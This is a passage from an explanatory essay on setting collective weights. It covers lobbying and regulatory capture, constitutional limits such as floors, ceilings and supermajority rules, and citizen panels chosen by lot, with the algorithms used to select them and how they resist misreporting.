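Lobbyists also influence officials by choosing what to tell them. Suppose there is an even chance that an industry association has studied whether a criterion matters much, and suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The association wants a yes and publishes the study only if that is the answer. If officials hear nothing, there may be no study, or the association may be hiding one. A careful official should then lower the probability of a yes from a half to a third. An official who assumes there is no study leaves it at a half. Even the careful official's estimate is too high when the association knows that the answer is no.

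A group would gain nothing by hiding a study that officials knew existed, because they would infer that the results hurt its case. Officials can therefore protect themselves by requiring groups to register studies before starting them. They can also listen to a rival with the opposite interest, if one exists and can afford its own research.

Lobbyists also save officials work. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist but lack the time or staff to act. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup made up more than 70 of the 85 lines of a financial regulation bill in a House of Representatives committee. Citigroup could benefit without changing any legislator's mind. In a weighting exercise, an understaffed agency might welcome a group's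 offer to draft the definitions of the criteria or run the simulations.

Officials may also think about their next job. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. An official who hopes to join an industry may go easy on it, though others may enforce the rules strictly to show how well they know them. Most members of a citizen panel chosen by lot have no such career to protect, but lobbies can still pressure them.

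In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole combined hidden information and private rewards in a model of capture. A legislature regulates a firm without knowing whether its costs are high or low. It relies on an agency, which sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. The agency can hide this proof but can't forge it. If the legislature never sees it, the firm can charge as if its costs were high and keep the difference.

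Suppose hiding the proof is worth 10 to the firm. The firm can't hand over cash, so it offers favours such as a future job, and each favour worth 1 to the agency's staff costs the firm 1.25. It can therefore offer favours worth at most 8 to them. The legislature can prevent the deal by paying the staff at least 8 for producing the proof. It can also reduce what the firm stands to gain, for example by covering more of the firm's actual costs instead of paying a fixed price. This weakens the firm's incentive to save money, so preventing capture has a cost even if nobody offers a favour. Limiting the agency's discretion also gives lobbies less to gain from influencing it, but makes less use of the agency's knowledge.

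The model also predicts that groups have more power when they benefit from the legislature being uninformed than when they benefit from it being well informed. The same could happen with collective weights. If staff leave out a study showing that a criterion matters less than people assumed, the weights will favour the group that wanted it hidden, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly.

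### Persuasion or capture?

An official who changes a weight after meeting a lobbyist may have learned something or may be returning a favour, and the new weight doesn't show which. To tell which, some researchers have looked at whom lobbyists approach. They reason that lobbyists who mostly talk to allies are probably supplying information, since allies need no bribe. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, argues that this evidence is too ambiguous to settle the matter. It is often unclear who counts as an ally, and even an ally may want something in return for extra effort.

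Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in 2014. To show capture, one has to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. The first requirement is often the hardest to meet. Collective weights may have no correct values to compare the result with, since people can reasonably disagree about how much urgency should count relative to survival.

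Capture is easier to detect when the quality of decisions can be measured. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, many of whom later work for law firms that apply for patents. The examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them, and those patents were of lower quality. This is very strong evidence of capture, because if the firms had simply made better arguments, the extra patents should have been at least as good as the others.

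Lobbying can arguably help officials set better weights. Each stakeholder's reported weights add up to 1, so they don't show how much that stakeholder has to lose. A hospital that spends $50,000 to oppose a change presumably expects the change to cost it at least that much. Gary Becker argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups also limits waste, because losers fight a policy harder as their losses grow relative to the winners' gains.

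The argument works best when both sides are organised and can afford to lobby. The consumers in Olson's example lose $20 million and spend nothing, and a poor patient may have more at stake than any hospital but no money to lobby with. Lobbying is therefore decent evidence that somebody has a stake but a poor measure of its size, and little can be inferred from a group's silence. Nobody knows how much damage lobbying does overall. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (2020), a research review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists the gap between actual policies and the best ones for society among the main unresolved questions.

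### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It gave equal weight to ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. Governments cared a great deal about their rank because investors and journalists followed it, and some governments paid the Bank for advice on reforms that could raise it.

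In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated data irregularities for the Bank's board. In the 2018 edition, China was about to drop from 78th to 85th place. Chinese officials had complained about earlier rankings, and the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, looked into changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's data to China's. It also found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, pressed staff to change specific data. Staff altered China's data on three topics, and China stayed in 78th place.

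For the 2020 edition, WilmerHale found that Djankov had told staff to make changes that put Saudi Arabia ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved countries. The Bank ended the index in September 2021. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role. The Fund's board reviewed the case and kept her in the job, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

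The equal weights did not protect the index, because staff changed the ratings. The evidence is unusually strong, since investigators could compare the original data with the altered data and read the emails sent in between. It shows improper pressure more clearly than capture, because the pressure on staff came from their own managers and WilmerHale did not establish that China had bought the change. But the managers knew what an important member government wanted at a time when the Bank needed its support, and that can be enough to influence ratings without an explicit request.

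### Lobbying over AI rules

AI companies have a lot at stake in regulation, and there are few of them, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organise easily. OpenAI reported to the US Congress that it spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported spending about $3 million in 2025, and Meta about $26 million, though Meta's total covers every issue it lobbies on. In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries in the EU's transparency register in 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, a third more than in 2023. That total also includes lobbying on issues other than AI.

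Companies and their investors spend more on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry's political spending is therefore divided over AI rules.

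Spending doesn't guarantee success either. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on US states enforcing their own AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ban. State attorneys general, several Republican governors and Anthropic's chief executive opposed it, and the Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. This is roughly what Grossman and Helpman's model predicts when both sides are organised. State governments already have staff, lawyers and access to Congress, unlike most people affected by AI.

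In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published in 2023. The EU's AI Act, as finally adopted, doesn't automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk and sets separate duties for them. This outcome is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with officials accepting a sensible argument, since the risk of such a model depends partly on what people use it for. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what OpenAI's own tests showed at the time and whether it shared any unfavourable results, which hardly anyone outside the company could have checked in 2022.

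## What can constitutional constraints achieve?

Lobbying is worthwhile only if officials can change the weights enough to matter. A constitutional constraint either limits how much they can change the weights or makes each change harder to push through. It also binds officials who have honest reasons to depart from it, so its value depends on how often officials would otherwise abuse their freedom.

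### Limits on the result and limits on the process

Some constraints restrict the weights or the decision directly. The mildest are floors and ceilings, such as a rule that urgency must have between 30% and 60% of the weight. A law can also set goals without numbers. The federal rules for organ allocation, for example, tell OPTN to make the best use of donated organs. Strict priority is more demanding, because officials must compare options on one criterion first and use the others only to break ties. If two criteria are rated in whole numbers from 0 to 100, a weighted score has the same effect when the first has more than 100/101 of the weight (about 99%), because one point on it then outweighs any difference on the second. Rights remove some options. If the law forbids ranking patients by race, for instance, officials cannot do so however much weight they give to efficiency.

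Other constraints govern how officials set the weights without fixing the weights themselves. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, often two thirds. A delay gives opponents time to organise, and if it is long enough, the people voting may not know who will gain. Publicity rules require officials to disclose their evidence, drafts and meetings with lobbyists. Review lets a court or an independent panel reject weights that conflict with the law or the evidence, though reviewers who rely on staff for information can miss a study that staff have hidden.

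The two kinds of constraint have different effects. A compulsory comment period would have delayed the OPTN Board's 2025 increase in the weight on placement efficiency, while a 12% ceiling on that weight would have prevented it.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose the weight on a criterion must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and whoever decides can choose any weight in that range:

| Who decides | Weight they want | Weight they get |
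|---|---|---|
| A committee captured by supporters of the criterion | 1 | 0.6 |
| A committee captured by its opponents | 0 | 0.3 |
| The public | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The public, after a change of mind | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the public wants a weight of 0.2, the ceiling reduces the damage done by the first committee from 0.8 to 0.4. The floor causes damage of 0.1 whenever the public decides for itself. A ceiling alone would avoid that damage but let the second committee ignore the criterion completely.

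Laussel and Long (2020), in *Tying the politicians' hands*, model a typical voter who writes a constitution for a future politician. The politician will know more about the circumstances but may want something different, and the voter can't predict in which direction. The best constitution then sets a floor and a cap and lets the politician choose freely in between. The range should be narrower the less predictable the politician is. The model assumes that, on average, politicians want what the typical voter wants. But capture usually pushes officials in one direction, so the limit on that side probably matters more. The model also ignores re-election, which may restrain politicians even without a constitution.

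With two criteria, these limits give stakeholders no reason to misreport if the organisers take a median. A misreport can only move the median away from what the stakeholder wants. Keeping the result between 0.3 and 0.6 never reverses the order of two results, so the misreport either changes nothing or moves the final weight further away. If three stakeholders want 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the median is 0.2 and the floor raises it to 0.3. The first stakeholder wants a lower weight, but no report they make can lower it. The limits in effect raise phantoms below 0.3 to 0.3 and lower those above 0.6 to 0.6, which gives another of Moulin's strategyproof medians.

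With three or more criteria, it matters when the organisers apply the floor. Suppose one stakeholder wants (0, 1, 0), another wants (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the first criterion must get at least 0.3. Independent Markets, the rule with evenly spaced moving phantoms, gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). If the organisers then raise the first weight to 0.3 and shrink the others in proportion, the result is (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), which is 1.3 from the first stakeholder's ideal in l1 distance. The first stakeholder can reduce that distance to 1.07 by reporting (0.4, 0.6, 0), which changes the result to (0.3, 0.47, 0.23). Asking for weight on the first criterion does not hurt the stakeholder, because the floor would raise it to 0.3 anyway, and the rule takes the weight from criterion 3.

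The solution is to apply the floor while the phantoms are still moving. Whenever a criterion's median is below its floor, the organisers use the floor instead, and they stop the phantoms when the total reaches 1. In the example, this gives (0.3, 0.47, 0.23) directly, and the misreport no longer changes the result. The proof for moving phantoms, which assumes l1 preferences, still holds because both of its steps remain valid with the floor. Ceilings work too, provided they add up to at least 1 and every phantom can eventually rise to 1.

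*Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation* (2023) introduces a more flexible constraint, which limits how far any criterion's share may differ from the average of the proposals. De Berg and colleagues prove that, with m criteria, this limit must be at least (m − 1)/(2m) for any continuous strategyproof rule that treats all stakeholders and all criteria alike. That is 0.33 for three criteria and 0.42 for six. A fixed floor protects a criterion more firmly, but it requires treating that criterion differently from the rest.

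### How large should the majority be?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic answer in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person choosing a voting rule for a group before any particular decision comes up. Two kinds of cost depend on how many members must agree.

External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to this person. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, for example, the town would spend far too much on roads. External costs fall as more members must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the person can then veto anything harmful.

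Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more members have to agree. The rise is very steep near unanimity because the last few members know nobody can replace them and can hold out for most of the gains. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if these were the only costs.

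The best majority is the one that minimises the sum. Suppose that when a share x of the group has to agree, external costs are 100 × (1 − x) and decision costs are 16/(1 − x):

| Share that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs are four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 32 | 82 | 232 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | **80** | 200 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 100 | **160** |
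| 90% | 10 | 160 | 170 | 200 |

The best majority is 60% in the first case and 80% in the second. Simple majority has no special status in this model, and a group should use different rules for different matters. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for changes to property rights, because such changes can severely harm individuals. By the same logic, a committee might set ordinary weights by simple majority but require a much larger majority to remove a floor that protects a small group of patients.

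The answer also depends on how well the person choosing fares under the current arrangements. Buchanan and Tullock count bargains that never happen among the decision costs. For someone who fares badly under the existing weights, missed bargains may be the largest of these costs and a good reason to want a smaller majority requirement.

### Which rules would survive a vote on themselves?

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote on the rule itself. In their model, a change passes if at least s members support it. When members vote on the rule, they don't know which changes will come up, only how likely each member is to support them. A rule is self-stable if no alternative rule could win the s votes needed to replace it.

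Suppose six of ten members each support a typical change with probability 99%, and the other four each with probability 1%. The six want s to be 4. If exactly three people support a change, they are almost certainly three of the six, so each of the six has a slightly less than even chance of being among them and would rather the change failed. If exactly four people support it, that chance is about two thirds, so each of the six would rather it passed. By similar reasoning, the other four want s to be 8.

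Simple majority (s = 6) doesn't last, because the six who prefer a threshold of 4 have just enough votes to adopt it. A threshold of 4 doesn't last either, since the four opponents of change have enough votes to raise it. Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are self-stable.

If all members are equally likely to support change, they all want simple majority rule, whatever that likelihood is. A more varied group may have no self-stable rule.

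Groups can avoid this by making the voting rule harder to change than ordinary policy. A simple majority rule for ordinary decisions is stable for every group if changing it requires unanimity. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, 11 of 16 members, just over two thirds, would vote to let less than a majority pass changes.

California had the reverse arrangement. Local school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule. A floor on a weight has the same weakness if a committee can repeal it with the same kind of vote it uses to set the weights.

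The model also shows that, when the threshold is at least a majority, members have a reason to reconsider it only while they are unsure which side of a decision they will be on. Once they know, any side with enough votes to change the threshold can win the decision without changing it, and the other side doesn't have the votes to change it.

### What rigid rules cost

Laffont examined the trade-off between flexibility and control in *Incentives and Political Economy* (2000). The first part assumes that a constitution can provide for every situation, and studies how it should control politicians and prevent capture, for example by dividing power between several bodies. The second part drops this assumption. A rigid constitution then forces officials to keep policies that no longer suit the circumstances, while a flexible one lets politicians use their discretion for private agendas.

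Suppose the right weight on urgency is 0.3 in normal years but 0.7 in an epidemic, which happens one year in five. A weight fixed at 0.3 is wrong by 0.4 in one year out of five, an average error of 0.08. Honest officials with full discretion would always choose the right weight. If captured officials always chose 0.7, they would be wrong by 0.4 in four years out of five, an average error of 0.32. The fixed weight is therefore better if the chance of capture is above 25%. If epidemics came every other year, the fixed weight would never be better.

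An emergency clause could combine the advantages of both by allowing 0.7 only when an independent body declares an epidemic. Lobbyists would then have a reason to pressure that body instead.

### Rights against unanimous preferences

Limits on the result can overrule a majority, which is often their purpose. They can also overrule everyone. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking options can do all of the following:

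- accept every possible combination of individual rankings
- avoid cycles
- follow unanimous preferences
- give at least two people a minimal right, meaning that each has at least one pair of options that their own preference alone decides.

Sen's example concerns two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
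|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If each person may decide whether to read the book, the collective ranking must put "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the ranking forms a cycle.

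One response is to disregard preferences about other people's private lives. Another is to let people trade their rights, so that Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions critics who think Sen's condition misdescribes what a right is. A right arguably lets its holder act in a certain way and doesn't rank whole states of society. That seems correct, but the practical conflict remains. If both do as they like, Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

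A floor can have a similar effect. Suppose every stakeholder wants weights of (0.1, 0.9), and a floor changes them to (0.3, 0.7). An option that scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second then beats one that scores 0 and 0.2, by 0.3 to 0.14, even though every stakeholder prefers the second option, by 0.18 to 0.1. Overriding their preference may be justified if the floor protects people who had no say, such as future patients, or if there is good reason to distrust the stakeholders' reports, but it is otherwise hard to defend.

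### Do the limits work in practice?

Much of the evidence on supermajority rules comes from US states, some of which require more than a simple majority of legislators to raise taxes. It is indirect evidence about weights, but it tests whether such rules change what legislatures do.

The most relevant study is Heckelman and Dougherty (2010), *Majority Rule versus Supermajority Rules*, which covers all 50 states from 1970 to 2008. It tests Buchanan and Tullock's idea that requiring larger majorities should prevent a majority from exploiting a minority without blocking policies that benefit nearly everyone. As the theory predicts, states that required larger majorities had lower taxes on narrow groups, while broad-based taxes were unrelated to the size of the majority required. But a low tax on oil companies, for example, could mean either that the rule protected them from exploitation or that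 they used it to block a tax most people wanted. The study therefore doesn't settle whether supermajority rules reduce the influence of interest groups.

Comparisons between states are also difficult because states choose their own rules. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, argues that states inclined towards high taxes are more likely to adopt supermajority rules, which makes the rules look less effective than they are. Knight controls for lasting differences between states, then uses the difficulty of amending each state's constitution to isolate the rules' effect, and concludes that the rules reduce taxes.

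The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea* compares averages instead. Since 1980, taxes had ranged from 9.7% to 10.8% of personal income in the seven states with strict rules, and from 9.7% to 10.9% in states without a broad constitutional requirement. The Center campaigns against such rules, and its comparison doesn't address Knight's point. If the seven states would otherwise have had higher taxes, one would expect an effective rule to produce similar averages.

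A more recent study, which its author summarised for the LSE (2019), found that states with a supermajority rule considered an average of 4.8 bills to raise taxes between 2013 and 2015, 2.3 fewer than other states. But it found little long-run effect. The evidence that supermajority rules reduce taxes is mixed, and none of these studies measures lobbying directly.

There is less evidence on mandated criteria and independent review, but the closure of US military bases is encouraging. Members of Congress used to protect bases in their own districts, and hardly any major base closed in the decade before 1988. Congress then gave the task to independent commissions, whose criteria put military value first. Congress had to accept or reject each list of closures as a whole. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations. The end of the Cold War would have led to some closures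 anyway, but the all-or-nothing vote made it much harder for a member to save a single base.

The evidence on import protection is less encouraging. The US International Trade Commission is an independent agency that applies legal tests to decide whether imports have injured an industry. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa found in 1997 that political pressure still affected its decisions. Industries did better if they had plants in the districts of members of Congress who oversaw trade policy.

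### Objections and replies

Making weights harder to change protects the existing ones, which a lobby may have shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a supermajority rule with a default option treats the two sides unequally, which may be justified by something like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Existing weights rarely deserve such a presumption. One remedy is to let them expire unless the deciders renew them, as OPTN's emergency change does after 12 months. But whatever applies after they expire becomes the new default, and a group that prefers it only has to block renewal. Floors and ceilings cause less of this problem because they don't favour any particular weight within the permitted range.

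Supermajority rules also give organised minorities a veto. In a legislature of 100, a lobby needs 51 votes to pass a measure by simple majority and 50 to block one. Under a two-thirds rule it needs 67 to pass one but only 34 to block one, so it can protect its existing favours more easily than it can win new ones. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warns that a few legislators and lobbyists can then hold up popular bills until they get concessions. Buchanan and Tullock's account of hold-outs predicts the same problem.

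Organisations can limit the damage by using a high threshold only for changes that weaken protection for people who can't easily organise. Appleby (2021), in *Designing the Tax Supermajority Requirement*, likewise argues that careful design can reduce the harm that tax supermajorities do to state finances. But someone still has to decide which changes weaken protection, and the parties will often disagree.

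Lobbyists may also try to influence the drafting, and if they succeed, the effects can last for decades. Writing the limits well before they take effect helps only if the drafters can't predict who will benefit. A hospital's managers may not know which patients they will treat in ten years, but they know where the hospital will be, so they can predict whether a high weight on distance will favor it. A drafting body whose members have no stake in the outcome would be safer, though it would still need advice from people who have one.

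Even well-drafted limits can fail when officials apply them. If officials double the length of a criterion's scale, a floor of 0.3 on its weight has half its former effect. If they split a criterion with a ceiling of 0.6 into two similar ones, each can have a weight of 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Drafters can prevent the rescaling by writing the floor as an exchange rate, for instance that one day of expected survival must count for at least 20 nautical miles. They can prevent the splitting by applying the ceiling to a whole group of related criteria. Such limits are harder to explain and need updating when the measurements improve. Vague goals such as "the best use of donated organs" need fewer updates, but much of the officials' discretion then passes to whoever interprets the goals.

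## What can deliberation by a stratified panel achieve?

A stratified panel is a group chosen by lot so that its make-up matches set shares of age, region, education and similar features. Officials, lobbies and professional bodies all stand to gain from particular weights or limits on them, but most people picked at random have much less at stake. They can also give the question several days, instead of the eight minutes that OPTN's participants took on average. The best-known kind of stratified panel, the citizens' assembly, hears experts, discusses a public question and recommends a policy. By 2021 more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running such panels, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

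### From invitations to a decision

Most organisers follow roughly the same steps:

1. They send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people.
2. Those who accept, typically 2 to 5%, form a pool of volunteers and report their age, education and other features.
3. The organisers set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must include 19 to 21 women.
4. A computer program, called a selection algorithm, randomly draws a panel that meets all the quotas.
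5. The members read briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups led by moderators.
6. They vote or agree on recommendations.

A deliberative poll, a format the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, ends with a survey that repeats the questions members answered at the start. To set collective weights, organisers could ask each member to report a weight vector at the end, but they would still need an aggregation rule to combine the reports.

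Choosing people by lot makes it harder to pack the group, but some self-selection remains because people can decline. Suppose a campaign has 5,000 committed supporters in a country of 5 million. All of them could answer an open online survey. If the organisers of a panel send 10,000 invitations, only about ten supporters will get one. But if all ten accept and only 3% of other people do, the supporters make up about 3% of those who accept, although they are 0.1% of the population.

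Random selection also makes bribery expensive before the draw. With 800 volunteers for 40 seats, a briber who wants 21 members would have to pay about 420 volunteers before the draw, but only 21 people afterwards. Organisers therefore have good reason to keep the selected members' names secret for as long as they can.

Quotas adjust the makeup of a panel much as reweighting adjusts a survey sample, and they have the same weakness. Equality by Lot's blog post *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) expresses doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool. A quota can fix the number of members who left school early, but most people who left school early would have ignored the invitation letter, and the few who accept may not be typical of them.

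### Giving volunteers a fair chance

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection when the pool doesn't match the population. Suppose graduates are 30% of the population but 60% of a pool of 400 volunteers. A panel of 40 that matches the population has 12 seats for the 240 graduates and 28 for the 160 other volunteers, so a graduate has a 5% chance of selection and anyone else has a 17.5% chance.

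Some of the inequality is avoidable. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, used to use a program called Legacy, which added members one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. In eight of the ten real assemblies that *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* examines, Legacy gave at least one volunteer a less than 0.4% chance of being selected. The volunteers with very low chances tended to have several overrepresented features. They would probably have been overrepresented in most other pools too, so they had hardly any chance of ever serving.

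Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues replaced Legacy with Leximin, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. In those eight assemblies, the lowest chance rose to between 2.4% and 8.6%. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats until no addition helps.

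Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned Leximin's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could work out their chances of being selected by counting the panels they were on.

However, leximin's lottery uses only a small number of panels, so two volunteers may always or never serve together just because of how the program searched. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every valid panel the same chance of being chosen, which makes the draw as unpredictable as the quotas permit. The method is called "maximum-entropy" because entropy is a measure of unpredictability. Repeatedly drawing 40 volunteers at random until a draw met the quotas would take far too long, so its program counts panels instead. It goes through the volunteers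 one by one and counts how many valid panels it could still complete with that person and how many without. If 300 of the 1,000 possible panels include the person, it adds that person with a probability of 30%. When there are too many quotas to count with, the program leaves some out of the count and discards draws that break them.

The method worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. The eight failures all involved at least eight categories of quotas. Its panels contained more distinct combinations of features than Leximin's. When de Azevedo and Gölz left out one category of quotas, such as age, to see whether panels would meet it by chance, often no panel on Leximin's list did. However, the method gives people less equal chances of being selected. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest chance had a median of 0.8%, compared with 5.2% under Leximin. A variant aims for Leximin's chances and otherwise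 makes the draw as random as possible, but it finished in time for only 48 of the 86 problems.

### Lying to get a seat

Organisers usually have to believe what volunteers report about themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-member panel on climate policy that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has about an 8% chance of being selected if everyone is honest (8 seats for 96 people), but one who claims to be less concerned has a 40% chance (2 seats for 5 people). If selected, that person takes a seat meant for someone who is less concerned. The organisers can't check an opinion, and anybody could guess which group would be short of volunteers.

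No algorithm can remove this incentive to lie, because quotas for underrepresented groups require a higher chance of selection for people who say they belong to them. A larger pool reduces the incentive. With 1,000 volunteers in the same proportions, lying would raise a person's chance of selection only from 0.8% to 4.9%.

Leximin can make the problem much worse. Suppose a panel of 20 must have ten urban and ten rural members, and ten graduates and ten non-graduates. The pool has 360 urban graduates, 20 rural graduates, 20 urban non-graduates and no rural non-graduates. All ten non-graduates must then be urban. They fill the urban seats, so no urban graduate can serve.

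Now one urban graduate claims to be a rural non-graduate. Only panels that include the liar have room for an honest urban graduate, and each has room for exactly one. Leximin makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, so it has to put the liar on every panel. The lie raises that person's chance from 0 to 100%. The proof by Flanigan and colleagues uses a pool of this kind.

They suggest penalising very high chances instead. The extreme version, Minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, look for a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

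highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance

The first part grows when somebody's chance is too high and the second when somebody's is too low. The number γ, usually 1, sets the balance between them. In the example, the four methods give the liar these chances:

| Method | 400 volunteers | 40,000 volunteers, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum entropy | 99.7% | 48% |
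| Goldilocks (γ = 1) | 95% | 9.5% |
| Minimax | 48% | 0.5% |

De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, their method resists misreporting about as well as any algorithm can as the pool grows. This guarantee helps little in the example with 400 volunteers, where nearly 300 times as many valid panels include the liar as leave them out. The ten assemblies in the 2021 article had between 70 and 1,727 volunteers. But the example is deliberately extreme, and real quotas usually allow a range. In most of the real data sets that Baharav and Flanigan examined, Goldilocks nearly matched Leximin on the lowest chance of selection and Minimax on the highest, so it is the best choice so far for organisers who worry about lying. They can also check documents for age and address, and avoid quotas on opinions unless they need them.

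### What discussion does to preferences

The evidence supports a more modest benefit from discussion than the hoped-for agreement, which would make the aggregation rule almost irrelevant. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked options on 13 issues before and after a weekend of discussion. For each issue, they looked for the left-to-right ordering of options that made the largest share of participants' preferences single-peaked. A share of 1 would rule out majority cycles.

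| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Over all 13 issues, the share rose by 0.10 on average. Average agreement on which option was best fell by 0.046, on an index that runs up to 1, but participants seem to have come to see the dispute in the same way. In a discussion of energy, for example, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can share this ordering but disagree about how much to pay for cleaner energy. The share rose by 0.15 among participants who knew the most at the end and by 0.05 among the rest, so participants were probably doing more than copying their favourite politicians.

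Most of these results are simple before-and-after comparisons. In New Haven, however, half the participants discussed the local airport first and the other half started with tax revenue sharing. That experiment suggested most of the increase came from the discussion itself.

This helps median rules, because people whose preferences are single-peaked along the shared line gain nothing by misreporting them. The three issues with moderate attention are the closest to a weighting exercise, since participants ranked goals such as low cost, environmental quality and secure supply. But even after discussion, only about 42% of their rankings fitted a single line. With several criteria, a panel might do better to settle the minor weights first and then take a median on the main trade-off, such as urgency against survival. However, using a single line could leave out people whose concern is something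 else, such as children.

Recent polls with control groups show that discussion changes opinions in less orderly ways. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online polls run with Meta in 2022 and 2023, which together covered nearly 7,900 people in 32 countries. They measured how far participants stayed in the same order relative to one another. The order stays the same if everyone moves towards the middle by the same proportion, but changes if some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics. On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, the order changed more among people who took part in discussions than in the control groups, who only answered the survey twice. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together, while those of discussion participants moved closer on some issues and further apart on others.

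Goyal and colleagues suggest that the reshuffling reflects reconsideration, but it could partly be noise, because people who answer less carefully after a long event also change places. The control groups neither deliberated nor got the briefing material, so the comparison can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of reading. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that panels merely drift towards the average. The evidence on polarisation is also mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, of which roughly half found increases and half found decreases, while *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research that found less polarisation after deliberative polls on complex policies, as opposed to symbolic questions of identity.

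### How can organisers and participants steer the discussion?

Whoever writes the agenda decides what the panel can choose. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that members of a deliberative poll can reconsider their opinions but still have to pick from a set list of options. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* gives a reporter's first-hand account of a poll on reforming American democracy. Fishkin and his colleagues had asked liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals, one of which was deliberative polling. Balancing left and right was sensible, but it didn't balance enthusiasts for deliberation against sceptics.

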